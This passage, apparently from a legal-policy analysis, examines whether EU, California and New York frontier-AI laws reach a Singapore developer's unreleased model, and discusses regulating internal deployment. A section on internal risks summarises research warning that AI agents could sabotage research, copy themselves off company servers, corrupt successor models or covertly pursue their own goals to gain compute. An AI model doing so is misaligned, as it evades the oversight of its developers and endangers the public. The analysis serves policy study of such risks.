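| Training | Notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk | EU | No, but disputed if the developer plans a European release |
| Training | Publish and follow a safety framework | California | Yes on the text |
| Training | Publish and follow a safety framework | New York | No |
| Developing, deploying or operating in the state | File a disclosure statement and pay a share of costs | New York | No |
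| Internal use | All of a provider's duties, if the use counts as placing the model on the market | EU | No, but disputed once staff in the Union use the model |
| Internal use | Send summaries of risk assessments | California | Yes on the text |
| Internal use | Send summaries of risk assessments | New York | No |
| Release | Documentation, copyright policy, training summary, EU representative | EU | No |
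| Release | Assess and reduce systemic risk, secure the model | EU | No |
| Release | Publish a transparency report | California | No, but yes on the text after a release in any country |
| Release | Publish a transparency report | New York | No |
| Incident | Report serious incidents | EU | No |
| Incident | Report within 15 days | California | Yes on the text |
| Incident | Report within 72 hours | New York | No |
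| Making a statement | Say nothing materially false about catastrophic risk | California | Yes on the text |
| Making a statement | Say nothing materially false about catastrophic risk | New York | No |
| Employing safety staff | Tell them their rights and do not retaliate | California | Yes on the text |

### One developer, five sets of facts

The five cases concern a company in Singapore in January 2027, when New York's law is in force. The company trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is twice the states' threshold and twenty times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It earned $900 million in 2026 and has no affiliates. It has no staff, customers or servers in the United States or the EU, and no plans to release the model in Europe. The Singapore-only case uses these facts unchanged, and the other four change only what the table mentions.

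| Case | EU AI Act | California, on the text | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff use the model only in Singapore | No duties | Every duty except the transparency report | No duties |
| Twelve engineers in Paris use it through a coding tool | Disputed | Every duty except the transparency report | No duties |
| A contractor in Brooklyn has remote access | No duties | Every duty except the transparency report | Every duty except the transparency report |
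| The developer has no revenue and used 3 × 10^26 FLOP | No duties | Incident reports, truthful statements and staff protections | No duties |
| The company sells the model only in South Korea | No duties | Every duty | No duties |

### A model used only in Singapore

Under Article 3(9) and (10) of the EU AI Act, the company has supplied nothing on the Union market, so it isn't a provider. The model's size doesn't change that, because even the Commission's strict reading of Recital 97 presupposes some link to the Union. The result would change if the company began selling a service in France that couldn't run without the model.

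Sending the model's output to Europe is less risky. In one of Pistillo's examples, a foreign developer does this with its research results. If the company opened a Lisbon office and only emailed it such results, the company would probably still not be the model's provider, because Article 2(1)(c) covers AI systems rather than models.

Under California's section 22757.11(h), the company is a frontier developer because it trained the model, and under subdivision (j) it is a large one because of its revenue. Neither provision mentions location. Read literally, the law therefore requires the company to have published a framework already and to send the state a summary of any assessment it makes of the risk from internal use. If it had earned $500 million or less in 2026, it would not have those two duties in 2027.

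A judge would probably hold that none of this applies to a company with no connection to California. That defence would be much weaker if the company started selling even a different frontier model there.

New York's section 1425 excludes the model because nobody has developed, deployed or operated it in the state. The exclusion probably would not apply if even one researcher in Manhattan had written code for the training run.

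### Twelve engineers in Paris

The engineers use a coding tool that the company built on its model, and they write software that the company sells in Asia. The result under EU law depends on whether the company has put the tool into service "for own use in the Union" under Article 3(11), because Recital 97 would then treat the model inside it as placed on the market.

The company might also count as a deployer of the tool, but that would matter much less because the Act doesn't list writing software as a high-risk use.

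The company's main defence is the exemption for purely internal processes. Under the European Commission's 2024 reading, a model with systemic risk can't use that exemption, so the company might try to show that its model isn't one. The Commission's guidelines would let it argue that the model's capabilities don't match those of the most advanced models at the time. But the Commission would consider how far the training compute exceeds the threshold, and exceeding it by a factor of twenty would weaken that argument.

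The argument could grow stronger over time, because the Commission expects the level of the most advanced models to rise. By 2029 a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP may be well behind them. If the Commission then accepted the argument, its strict reading would no longer block the exemption, but the company would still have to meet the exemption's conditions.

If the company loses, its duties will cover the whole model, not just the twelve logins. It will have to publish a summary of the training content, even though no outsider can use the model, and include the model's use in Singapore in its risk assessment. Pistillo quotes a measure in the code of practice under which signatories continue to develop or use a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. For a signatory, a small office in Paris could therefore affect whether engineers in Singapore may keep using the model.

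A developer can more easily keep a model secret while complying with California's law. The framework describes the developer's methods and doesn't have to name an unreleased model, and the summaries of risk from internal use are confidential.

Who employs the engineers could matter as much as where they are. Companies often employ foreign staff through a local subsidiary. If a French subsidiary employs the twelve engineers, the Singapore company has made the model available to another legal person in the Union. That weakens its best argument under Article 3(10), that it has supplied the model to nobody. The subsidiary might also count as a "third party" under California's law, in which case the company would have deployed the model and would owe a transparency report.

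The company can avoid the EU dispute by blocking the Paris office's access before the first login.

In California, the engineers' work is internal use, so the company should take it into account in any assessment it summarises for the state. The twelve engineers probably aren't "covered employees" under the whistleblower rules, since they write software and don't manage the risk of critical safety incidents. New York's law still doesn't apply, because section 1425 requires a link to that state. It could apply if one of the engineers moved to Manhattan and worked on the model itself.

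### A contractor in Brooklyn

A self-employed contractor logs in from home in Brooklyn and scores the model's answers, and the company uses the scores for reinforcement learning. The company has therefore probably developed the model partly in New York, which is enough for the state's law to apply under section 1425.

Changing the contractor's job may not help. If the contractor uses the model to write advertising copy, the main purpose of the access is neither development nor evaluation. The company has arguably deployed the model to a third party in New York, and it owes a transparency report in both states. The company has a good argument only if the contractor looks for faults and the company never trains the model on the findings.

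Suppose the contractor had stopped work on 31 December 2026, the day before the Act took effect. The company would have no reason to register, because it would no longer be developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state. It would probably still need a framework and be required to report incidents, because section 1425 of the New York State Senate text covers models that "are developed" in New York. For a finished model, that phrase most naturally includes past work.

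The company could try to remove the link by going back to a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved before it used the contractor's scores, and repeating the later training with scores from elsewhere. New York would then struggle to show that anyone had developed the resulting model there, unless the contractor's work had influenced it in some other way.

If the link remains and the contractor is still working, the company must register, and it can't simply reuse a framework written for California. In California, large developers must describe how they "approach" each of ten topics. New York requires them to describe "in detail" how they handle the same topics, so a general statement of principles might satisfy California's law but not New York's.

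A contractor who reported a safety concern would have to rely on section 740 of New York's Labor Law, which counts individual independent contractors as employees.

None of this affects the EU result, because a contractor in Brooklyn doesn't create a link to the Union market. The California duties are the same as in the Singapore-only case, as long as the contractor has access mainly to develop or evaluate the model.

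### A developer with no revenue

This company depends on money from investors. It has used 3 × 10^26 FLOP, 50% more than the company in the other cases, and only its staff in Singapore use the model.

In California, the company isn't a large frontier developer under section 22757.11(j) because its revenue doesn't exceed $500 million, so it needs neither a framework nor internal-use summaries. It must still report critical safety incidents, make no false statements about catastrophic risk and respect its safety staff's right to report concerns. SB 53 sets no civil penalties for a small developer, so the staff rules may be the most practical threat, because an employee who wins a retaliation case can also recover reasonable lawyers' fees.

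The result reverses if a parent that earned more than $500 million in 2026 controls the company.

New York's law doesn't apply because the model has no link to the state. If the company hired the Brooklyn contractor, it would have to report incidents within 72 hours and avoid false statements, but it wouldn't have to register or publish a framework. The Act gives private parties no right to sue, so someone injured by the model couldn't bring a claim under it over a missing incident report.

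New York's Attorney General can't seek the Act's civil penalties from a small developer but might still be able to act under existing law. Section 1424 preserves existing remedies, and section 63(12) of the state's Executive Law lets the Attorney General seek court orders against businesses that repeatedly break the law. The developer could object on the same grounds as a small developer in California.

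The company has no EU duties because its model stays off the Union market, not because it has no income. If it opened the Paris office, it would face the same dispute as its richer counterpart. Its maximum fine would be the fixed €15 million, because 3% of its revenue would be zero. For the company with $900 million in revenue, 3% is $27 million, so that would be the maximum instead.

### Customers in South Korea only

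If the developer sells the model in South Korea, California also requires a transparency report, because the definition of "deploy" in section 22757.11(e) does not limit where the customer is.

Under the text of California's law, this company has more duties than the developer in any of the other cases, although nobody in California can use its model. It could avoid the transparency report by selling only the model's output. For example, if its staff used the model to translate documents for Korean customers, the model itself would never be available for those customers to use.

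The EU Act doesn't apply while the company supplies the model for use in South Korea. Under paragraphs 58 and 59 of the European Commission's guidelines, it would apply if a customer in Seoul built the model into a product and sold it in Spain, unless the company had clearly excluded the EU market.

The customers' own staff are another risk. If a Korean carmaker buys access in Seoul and gives logins to engineers at its factory in Slovakia, the developer is supplying the model, through an API, to people who use it in the Union. The Commission would have a strong argument that the model is on the Union market, regardless of the invoice address. If the carmaker also gives logins to an office in Manhattan, the developer has probably deployed the model in New York as well. A developer that wants to sell only in South Korea should therefore restrict where people can use the model, as well as where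 it signs contracts.

Even if the company avoids the EU and New York laws, it would still need to check its sales against South Korea's AI law, which has been in force since January 2026.

### What the developer has to give up

To stay outside New York's law entirely, the company has to keep the model's developers, users and running copies out of the state. That restricts a company that wants to hire in Manhattan, but the company can check whether it has met all three conditions.

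Almost none of the EU Act applies to a model kept abroad unless the company plans to release it in Europe, staff in the Union use it, or European products or services depend on it. The company controls the first two conditions but has less control over the third, because a customer's customer may sell those products or services in Europe.

As California's law is written, a company can't avoid its duties by choosing a different location. If it releases the model to no one, it avoids only the transparency report. It has to stay below the revenue threshold to avoid the framework and the summaries, and below the compute threshold to avoid the rest. Its better protection is to argue that the statute doesn't apply to a company with no connection to California, but a compliance team can't confirm in advance that this argument would succeed.

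DLA Piper (2025), writing about the first version of New York's law, found it unclear whether any developer would be covered by one state's law and not the other's. The Singapore-only company is an example, because the text of California's law covers it and the text of New York's doesn't. It is hard to find a developer covered only by the text of New York's law, since the two laws now share their main definitions and only New York's adds a territorial limit. But court rulings could easily leave a developer covered only by New York's law. That law probably covers the company with a contractor in Brooklyn and no ties to California, and a Californian judge would probably hold that SB 53 doesn't reach it.

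### Common errors

- Treating an unreleased model as an unregulated one. In the Singapore-only case this would mean overlooking five Californian duties, including a framework that was probably due when training began. A model's time in-house may also be short. Pistillo cites an estimate by METR, from early 2026, that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. A developer that begins its release documents only after deciding to release may have very little time to finish them.
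- Forgetting affiliates. A laboratory's own accounts can't show whether it is a large developer. It should check its affiliates' revenue every January and again at each funding round, in case a new investor has gained control.
- Ignoring remote staff. Personnel records show where people have their jobs, which may not be where they log in. An engineer from the Singapore office who spends the spring working from Lisbon can raise the same EU question as the Paris team. Access logs are better evidence, and they should include contractors and customers' employees.
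- Relying on a weak exclusion clause. Suppose the contract with a Korean customer permits use "in the Republic of Korea only". That restricts where the customer may run the model, but the customer could say that it did run the model in Korea, inside a product that people in Spain were using. The clause should also forbid building the model into products for the Union. Even a perfect clause has no effect on the Californian duties, which don't depend on where customers are.
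- Using a summary of New York's old law. The version signed in December 2025 measured spending on compute. At $2 per chip-hour, the run of the developer with no revenue would cost roughly $417 million, far above the old $100 million test, so a reader who relied on an old summary would wrongly classify the company as a large developer.

### Duties that a state may be unable to enforce

A state may be unable to enforce a duty against a company with no presence or assets there. An American court needs jurisdiction over the company before it can impose a penalty, and training a model in Singapore doesn't obviously provide it. Even if the state won a judgment, it would have to find assets to collect. Courts in common-law countries, including Singapore, traditionally refuse to enforce another country's penalties. The European Commission would have similar trouble collecting a fine from a company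 with no assets in the EU. This can change quickly if the company opens an office, signs a customer or acquires a business in one of these places, so it should know which duties it has been ignoring before it does so.

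## Whether the laws should reach models that are never sold

The Singapore company falls outside two of the three laws if it keeps its model, and everyone who works on it, in Singapore. That makes sense if the danger comes mainly from customers. But several researchers have argued since 2025 that much of the danger comes from what happens inside AI companies, and if they are right, this is a serious omission.

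### Risks that need no customers

Crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys protect buyers, so it makes sense to require the tests before sale. In a January 2025 essay for METR, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, Lawrence Chan argues that powerful AI is different because it endangers people who never bought it. Thieves can steal the weights, employees can misuse the model in secret, and an AI agent with a goal its developers didn't intend can sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's computers, possibly while it is still in training.

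Chan adds that training is harder to undo than release. If a company takes a model off sale, customers can no longer misuse it, but someone can steal the weights for as long as the company keeps them. Chan therefore wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before staff use a model widely, to publish their policies on internal use, and to protect whistleblowers better.

Acharya and Delaney, in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, think the industry's security is probably too weak to stop the most capable thieves, including governments. They also expect future models could run unauthorised copies of themselves on company servers or corrupt the models that succeed them. Some harm to outsiders has already happened. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, attributes the break-in at Hugging Face to unreleased models, and the victim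 could just as easily have been in another country.

The most speculative part of the case concerns companies that use AI to build better AI. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that AI researchers are these companies' scarcest staff. A company therefore has a strong reason to give research work to its best model, and may come to gain more by keeping that model to itself than by selling it. If the model secretly pursues goals of its own, it can use the work to gain computing power and access without the staff noticing. Even with an obedient model, a company could become extremely powerful before any government knew.

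This was largely a forecast when Stix and colleagues wrote it, but there is now some evidence for the first step, that internal models speed up research. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed some 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The speedup estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when METR adds other companies' models.

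METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR didn't report any sabotage, which is a separate issue from faster research.

These are good arguments for some government supervising unreleased models, but weaker ones for California or the EU supervising a model in Singapore. Acharya and Delaney, for example, want the US government to look more closely at internal systems and help defend the industry, which it can do without regulating companies abroad. The case for regulating foreign developers also depends on the possibility that their home government does nothing and that the damage occurs in other countries. Both are realistic, but the same is true of many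 other foreign dangers, such as a neighbour's nuclear reactor, and countries usually deal with those by treaty.

### How far ahead the internal models are

The two-month average in METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 suggests that strong models take longer than a few weeks to go on sale. If they all went on sale within a few weeks, a law tied to release would miss little.

Any such figure depends on which dates one compares. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before its announcement. The delay would be longer if measured to general release. In a chart from its Anthropic study, METR dated internal models from when most employees could use them, which leaves out any earlier use by a small team.

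In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used that chart to calculate the daily gap in capability instead of the delay. The gap averaged about five points on the index METR used between late February and late September 2026. The delay can change even if the gap stays the same. A five-point lead equals five months if models gain one point a month, but only two and a half months if they gain two. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the delay to grow as well, because preparing a model for customers takes work that contributes nothing to building the next one.

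Although two months is a short wait for a safety report, it is more than enough time for someone to steal a model. The average delay before release also leaves out models that are never released.

### The case for stopping at the market

Market access is both the justification for product law and the means of enforcing it. The AI Office can restrict a company's sales in Europe, so a company that wants to sell there will answer its letters, but one with no European sales can ignore them. If the EU extended its duties to companies without European sales, the conscientious ones would pay to comply and the reckless ones would carry on as before. If a reckless company later opened a European office, the EU could enforce the duties against it, but perhaps years after the company trained the dangerous model.

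Regulating conduct abroad can also provoke other governments. In 2012 the EU began charging airlines for the carbon emissions of whole flights to and from Europe, including the parts outside European airspace. Although the Court of Justice had upheld the scheme, China told its airlines not to take part, the US Congress passed a law that let the government forbid American airlines to comply, and the EU backed down and charged only for flights within Europe. A model that stays in Singapore has a much weaker link to Europe than an aircraft that lands there, and its developer could also face conflicting orders from two governments.

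Supporters of a broader reach can point to competition law. In *Intel* (2017), the Court of Justice accepted that EU competition rules can cover conduct abroad if it will foreseeably have immediate and substantial effects in the Union. An unreleased model fits that test badly because, although its effects could be enormous, it usually has none, and a risk of theft is hard to describe as an immediate effect.

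If duties begin with training, they also burden research, because a laboratory has to hire lawyers before it knows whether an experiment works. The concern is modest because few academic projects come anywhere near 10^26 operations, and Stix and colleagues limit their proposals to the most advanced systems. It would be greater if the EU applied its full set of duties at 10^25 operations to models that never leave the laboratory. The public would learn little of use from a summary of the training data for a model that nobody outside can try.

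Models that are never sold are also harder to check. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), a regulator can buy access to a public chatbot and test it, but internal use produces no outside signal, so governments depend on what the company discloses. Even a willing company discloses selectively. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR had still seen that evidence, and it could publish its main conclusions. Outsiders can therefore check an unsold model if the developer gives them access, but a foreign regulator has little to offer in exchange.

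These objections are convincing against extending every duty to every foreign model, but much less so against a duty to report stolen weights. Such a report places little burden on the developer, doesn't require an inspection, and could help the countries that the thieves might target next.

### Delayed releases and relocated training

Companies have delayed or withheld AI products in Europe because of regulation. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the EU in July 2023, nearly four months after its launch in the United States and Britain, following questions from the Irish privacy regulator. Apple held back several AI features in 2024, citing the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law. Meta withheld its multimodal models the same year and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment.

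All three decisions came before the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models applied. Meta may have had the coming rules in mind, but privacy and competition law explain most of this better. Tencent's exclusion of the EU in 2025 was closer in time to those duties. But the same licence excluded the United Kingdom, which had no comparable law on AI models, so the AI Act can't be the whole explanation. Tencent released Hy3 without territorial limits in July 2026, weeks before the Commission's enforcement powers began, which would be surprising if the Act were keeping large models out of Europe.

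No developer appears to have said publicly that it moved its training because of any of these three laws. The closest any came was in May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that the company might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act. Within days, he said it had no plans to leave.

The lack of examples isn't surprising, because companies would benefit from moving only under New York's law, which isn't yet in force. If companies start hiring in Boston for jobs they would have based in Manhattan, that will be the first good evidence of relocation, though the law's effect could be hard to separate from that of rents and salaries.

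Some developers are also considering whether to withhold their best models from everyone. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and reports that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. They cite safety rather than the cost of complying with a statute. Anonymous employees may not know everything their executives consider, and Patel suspects that companies will also fear a political reaction if each release threatens more jobs. But the transparency report required by California's SB 53 costs very little compared with the revenue from a leading model, so the law is unlikely to change a developer's decision.

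If companies withhold their best models, laws tied to release will cover a shrinking share of the most capable systems. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

### Duties on the company

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment that frontier AI rules should apply to companies rather than models. Many of the relevant safeguards, such as securing servers, vetting staff and deciding who may use a new system, are company-level measures. One set of rules could cover the model a company sells, its unreleased successor and a smaller distilled model that falls below every compute threshold.

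SB 53 does this in part, since the framework it requires is a company-wide document. A trigger based on AI development spending would also cover a well-funded laboratory with no customers. The laboratory could avoid the trigger by splitting its work among companies with separate budgets, so the rule would need to count the combined spending of affiliates and perhaps close partners.

This approach determines which models a regulated company must account for, but not which state may regulate the company. A Singapore developer with nothing in California is no easier for a Californian court to reach under a company-based law than under any other.

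### Market access as leverage

A state could instead allow a company to sell one model only if it discloses information about all its models. Suppose the Singapore company wants to sell a modest model in France while it keeps a stronger one at home. The EU could require it to disclose that the stronger model exists, what its main dangerous capabilities are and how the company secures it. California's framework duty probably already works somewhat like this for large developers that do business in the state.

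Of the four remedies, this one makes the best use of market regulators' power, because a developer that lied about its internal model would risk losing existing customers. The condition would not reach a company that sells nothing in the market, and a company could avoid it by selling through somebody else. For example, an independent French firm might buy a distilled model outright and sell it under its own name. Regulators would have to trace the technology back to the laboratory that supplied it, which is difficult if the contract is secret. Some developers might also give up the market to protect their secrets, though they are less likely to give up the whole EU than a single American state.

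A confidential page on security and dangerous capabilities is a reasonable condition of entering the market. A demand for full training records would look more like an attempt to run the company's foreign research, and could provoke a reaction like the one to the airline scheme.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes US legislation with limits on how fast AI can improve itself. As Patel describes one of these ideas, a company would have to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a new model to help build a better one. Patel would require the company to offer the model to the public for at least 90 days before using it this way. Developers could still keep models unsold, but they couldn't use them to help build better ones, which is the use that worries Stix and colleagues most.

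The reasoning is that if a model is too poorly controlled to release to the public, it is also too poorly controlled to design its successor. This is persuasive for models that deceive their developers but less so for misuse, because an obedient model could be fairly safe with vetted researchers and dangerous if anyone could buy access. Patel accepts that companies need time to build safeguards, and would allow the public version to refuse advanced AI research. A company could still evade the rule by releasing the model at a price almost no one would pay, or by describing work on the successor as something else. And a US statute limited to American developers wouldn't apply to the laboratory in Singapore.

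### Reports from computing providers

Training a frontier model takes a lot of hardware. At the speed assumed earlier for Nvidia's H100, a run of 1.15 × 10^26 operations needs about 33,000 chips for 100 days. If a developer rents those chips, the supplier would almost certainly notice a run that large, and the supplier may be American even if the developer isn't. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to report certain large training runs by foreign customers.

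Reporting by suppliers would reveal developers that regulators had never heard of, including those with no revenue or plans to sell. It would work before a model is released and wouldn't rely on the developer's honesty. But a cloud company sees how many chips a customer uses, and often can't tell what the customer is training or whether anything dangerous results, so its report may only give regulators a reason to ask questions.

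A determined customer could evade the rule fairly easily. If the company split the computing equally among four providers, each would supply about 2.9 × 10^25 operations, well below the states' threshold. Regulators could set a lower reporting threshold and combine the reports, but they would then collect data on many harmless customers. They would also have to identify the people behind shell companies. A developer that owns its chips, or rents them from a provider in a country without the rule, wouldn't appear in the reports. The rule would therefore work best against developers that depend on American cloud companies, and it could encourage some of them to get their computing elsewhere.

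### Agreements between states

Singapore's government is best placed to inspect a data centre in Singapore, because it can send officials, compel answers and punish a refusal without anyone disputing its jurisdiction. States could agree that each will supervise its own developers and warn the others of serious incidents. Such an agreement would cover models whether or not they were for sale, and would spare developers from conflicting orders.

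The 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which governments negotiated within months of the Chernobyl disaster, is a precedent. It obliges a state to tell others about an accident that could spread significant radiation across borders. Workers at a Swedish power station detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union admitted the accident. The main weakness of an AI version is that a stolen copy of a model gives other countries no such signal to detect.

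States would therefore need some way to check on one another. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, and he wants legislation to include them. Evaluators trusted by several governments could confirm that a developer reports its incidents, without the developer's secrets having to be sent abroad. But a state would keep evaluators out of a secret military project, and a developer could move to a country that hadn't signed the agreement.

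Political progress is modest so far. Amodei welcomes White House steps toward an incident hotline with China, which could speed up warnings once a government has decided to give them. The California and New York legislatures could take a smaller step without a treaty by extending the existing allowance for equivalent federal incident rules to reports filed with a trusted foreign regulator. A developer in Singapore would then write only one report during an emergency, and its own government would see it first.
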